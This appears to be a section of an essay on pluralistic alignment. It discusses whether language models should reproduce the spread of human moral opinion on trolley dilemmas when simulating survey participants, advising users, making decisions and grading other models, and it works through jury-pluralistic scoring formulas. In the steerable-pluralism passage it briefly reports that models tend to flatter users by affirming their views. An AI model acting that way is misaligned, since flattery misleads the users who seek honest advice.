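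Even when the population is named, a model can match its overall split and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size. In one, 80% choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that reverses these figures is off by 60 percentage points for each group, yet its overall share for A is 50%, the same as the population's. Checking each group separately would reveal the problem, but estimates for small groups are imprecise. If 17% of people approve of pushing, a survey of 1,000 has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, while a subgroup of 50 has one of 5.3.

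Any target based on human answers requires choosing a population, even if the target is the majority's answer. Switching from Hauser and colleagues' respondents to the Moral Machine's changes a distributional target from 11% in favor of pushing to 51%, while a majority target changes from never pushing to always pushing. Matching the distribution is therefore less sensitive to the choice of population than the usual alternative of matching the majority, though a developer should still say which population the model is supposed to match and why.

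### Simulating research participants

The case for matching is strongest when a model stands in for people. Sorensen and colleagues call such matching "distributional pluralism" and consider it crucial for piloting surveys and simulating populations. A model that gives only the most popular answer would often misrepresent the public, because many questions have no clear majority. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined international opinion surveys and found that no answer had more than 60% support in 56.8% of cases, counting each question once per country.

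The spread also affects how researchers plan experiments. In Park and colleagues' scarf-and-coat replication, GPT-3.5's narrow range of answers helped raise Cohen's d from 0.78 to 9.25. A researcher needs about 27 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.78 with the usual 80% probability, but would seem to need only two or three if the effect were 9.25.

Correcting for noise would be a mistake when a simulation is meant to predict survey results. Real participants misread questions and change their minds, and the simulation has to include this. If 17% of participants will answer that pushing is permissible, a model that gives that answer in 13% of runs predicts the survey less accurately than one that gives it in 17%, even if 13% is a better estimate of how many people believe it.

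### Advising

A person who asks a model whether to push the man gains nothing from an answer chosen at random. In the May 2023 experiment, 70% accepted the push when ChatGPT argued for it and 27% when it argued against it, so the answers of at least 43% of people depended on the advice. If ChatGPT had argued for the push to a random half of them and against it to the other half, about 48% would have accepted it, close to the Moral Machine's 51%. The public would look as divided as before, but chance would have decided the judgment of at least 43% of users.

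*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* calls consistency an uncontroversial requirement for a moral adviser, and a model that gave each answer as often as people do would violate it by design. Existing models already violate it in other ways. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Their verdicts mostly stayed the same after superficial edits but were highly sensitive to changes in the story's point of view.

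Consistency alone isn't enough, since a consistent adviser with a mistaken view misleads everyone in the same direction. A model could give the same verdict each time and also report the disagreement. It might say that it would not push the man, but that between 11% and 51% of people in large surveys accept doing so. Russo and colleagues argue for pluralism because people who seek moral advice benefit from seeing diverse viewpoints, especially in ambiguous situations. Reporting the disagreement fits that argument better than matching does, because a user who asks once and gets a randomly drawn verdict sees only one viewpoint.

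It is uncertain how well reporting disagreement would work. Users in the 2023 experiment responded to the recommendation and seemed to pay little attention to the reasons for it, so they might also ignore a sentence about other people's views. The percentages could also sway users, because people tend to conform to what others think, although Teng and colleagues note that such effects typically fade within about three days. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl would prefer chatbots to give no verdict on moral questions and ideally to present arguments on both sides. They add that a chatbot can easily learn to recognize a trolley problem but may miss the subtler dilemmas of everyday life. The experiments on trolley advice tested only one-sided recommendations, so they can't show which of these answers would serve users best.

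Steerable pluralism is another option. A model could ask what the user cares about and explain what follows from it. Its answers would then vary with users' values rather than by chance. The risk is flattery, since earlier research found that models tend to affirm users' perspectives instead of questioning them.

### Deciding

A system that has to act, such as a self-driving car, must choose one option even when the public splits 83% to 17%. It could choose by lottery, with odds that match the public's split. Feffer and colleagues discuss one such lottery, called random dictatorship, in which the system picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 20% minority then wins 20% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by misreporting their views. Following one person's whole set of preferences also avoids the odd combinations of decisions that can come from drawing separately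 for each dilemma.

The main objections to following one randomly drawn person's answer are that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. Feffer and colleagues also cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser's doubt that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions". If the system makes a new draw for each case, it may treat two identical cases differently, and the victims could reasonably demand an explanation. Public disagreement explains why the question is hard, but not why one person died and another in the same position did not.

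A minority can sometimes get its share of influence without a lottery for each decision. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies voting rules that aim to give groups proportional influence over a series of decisions, and includes a small experiment with Moral Machine data. Such rules seem fair for decisions like which park to repair first. They are harder to defend in the footbridge case, where giving the minority its turn means killing a man whom most people think it is wrong to push. Proportional influence makes sense only among permissible options, so someone has to settle first whether pushing is one of them.

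### Scoring other models

Developers also use models to grade other models' answers, either in benchmarks or to provide the reward in training. If a grader sampled its verdicts in proportion to public opinion, the same answer could pass on one run and fail on the next. Always siding with the majority would make the grader consistent, but it would train the other model to ignore minority views.

Sorensen and colleagues propose what they call jury-pluralistic benchmarks, which estimate how each member of a chosen population would score a response and then combine the scores with an explicit formula. For $n$ jurors with scores $j_1$ to $j_n$, one family of formulas is

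$$w_\alpha = \left[\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how much weight the unhappiest jurors get. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is the ordinary average. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula as written is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

In a hypothetical example, five jurors score two responses to the footbridge case out of 10. The first firmly rejects pushing, and four jurors give it 9 while the fifth gives it 1. The second sets out both sides, and all five give it 6.

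| Formula | Firm rejection | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Average ($\alpha = 0$) | 7.4 | 6 |
| Geometric mean ($\alpha = 1$) | 5.8 | 6 |
| Lowest score ($\alpha \to \infty$) | 1 | 6 |

The firm rejection wins on the average and loses on the other two formulas, even though the jurors' opinions stay the same. The grader needs the spread of people's opinions to calculate any of these scores, but its own verdicts need not vary. Estimating each juror's scores takes a lot of data, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that different people's scores may not be comparable. A 6 from one juror may express more enthusiasm than a 9 from another, in which case even the average has no clear meaning.
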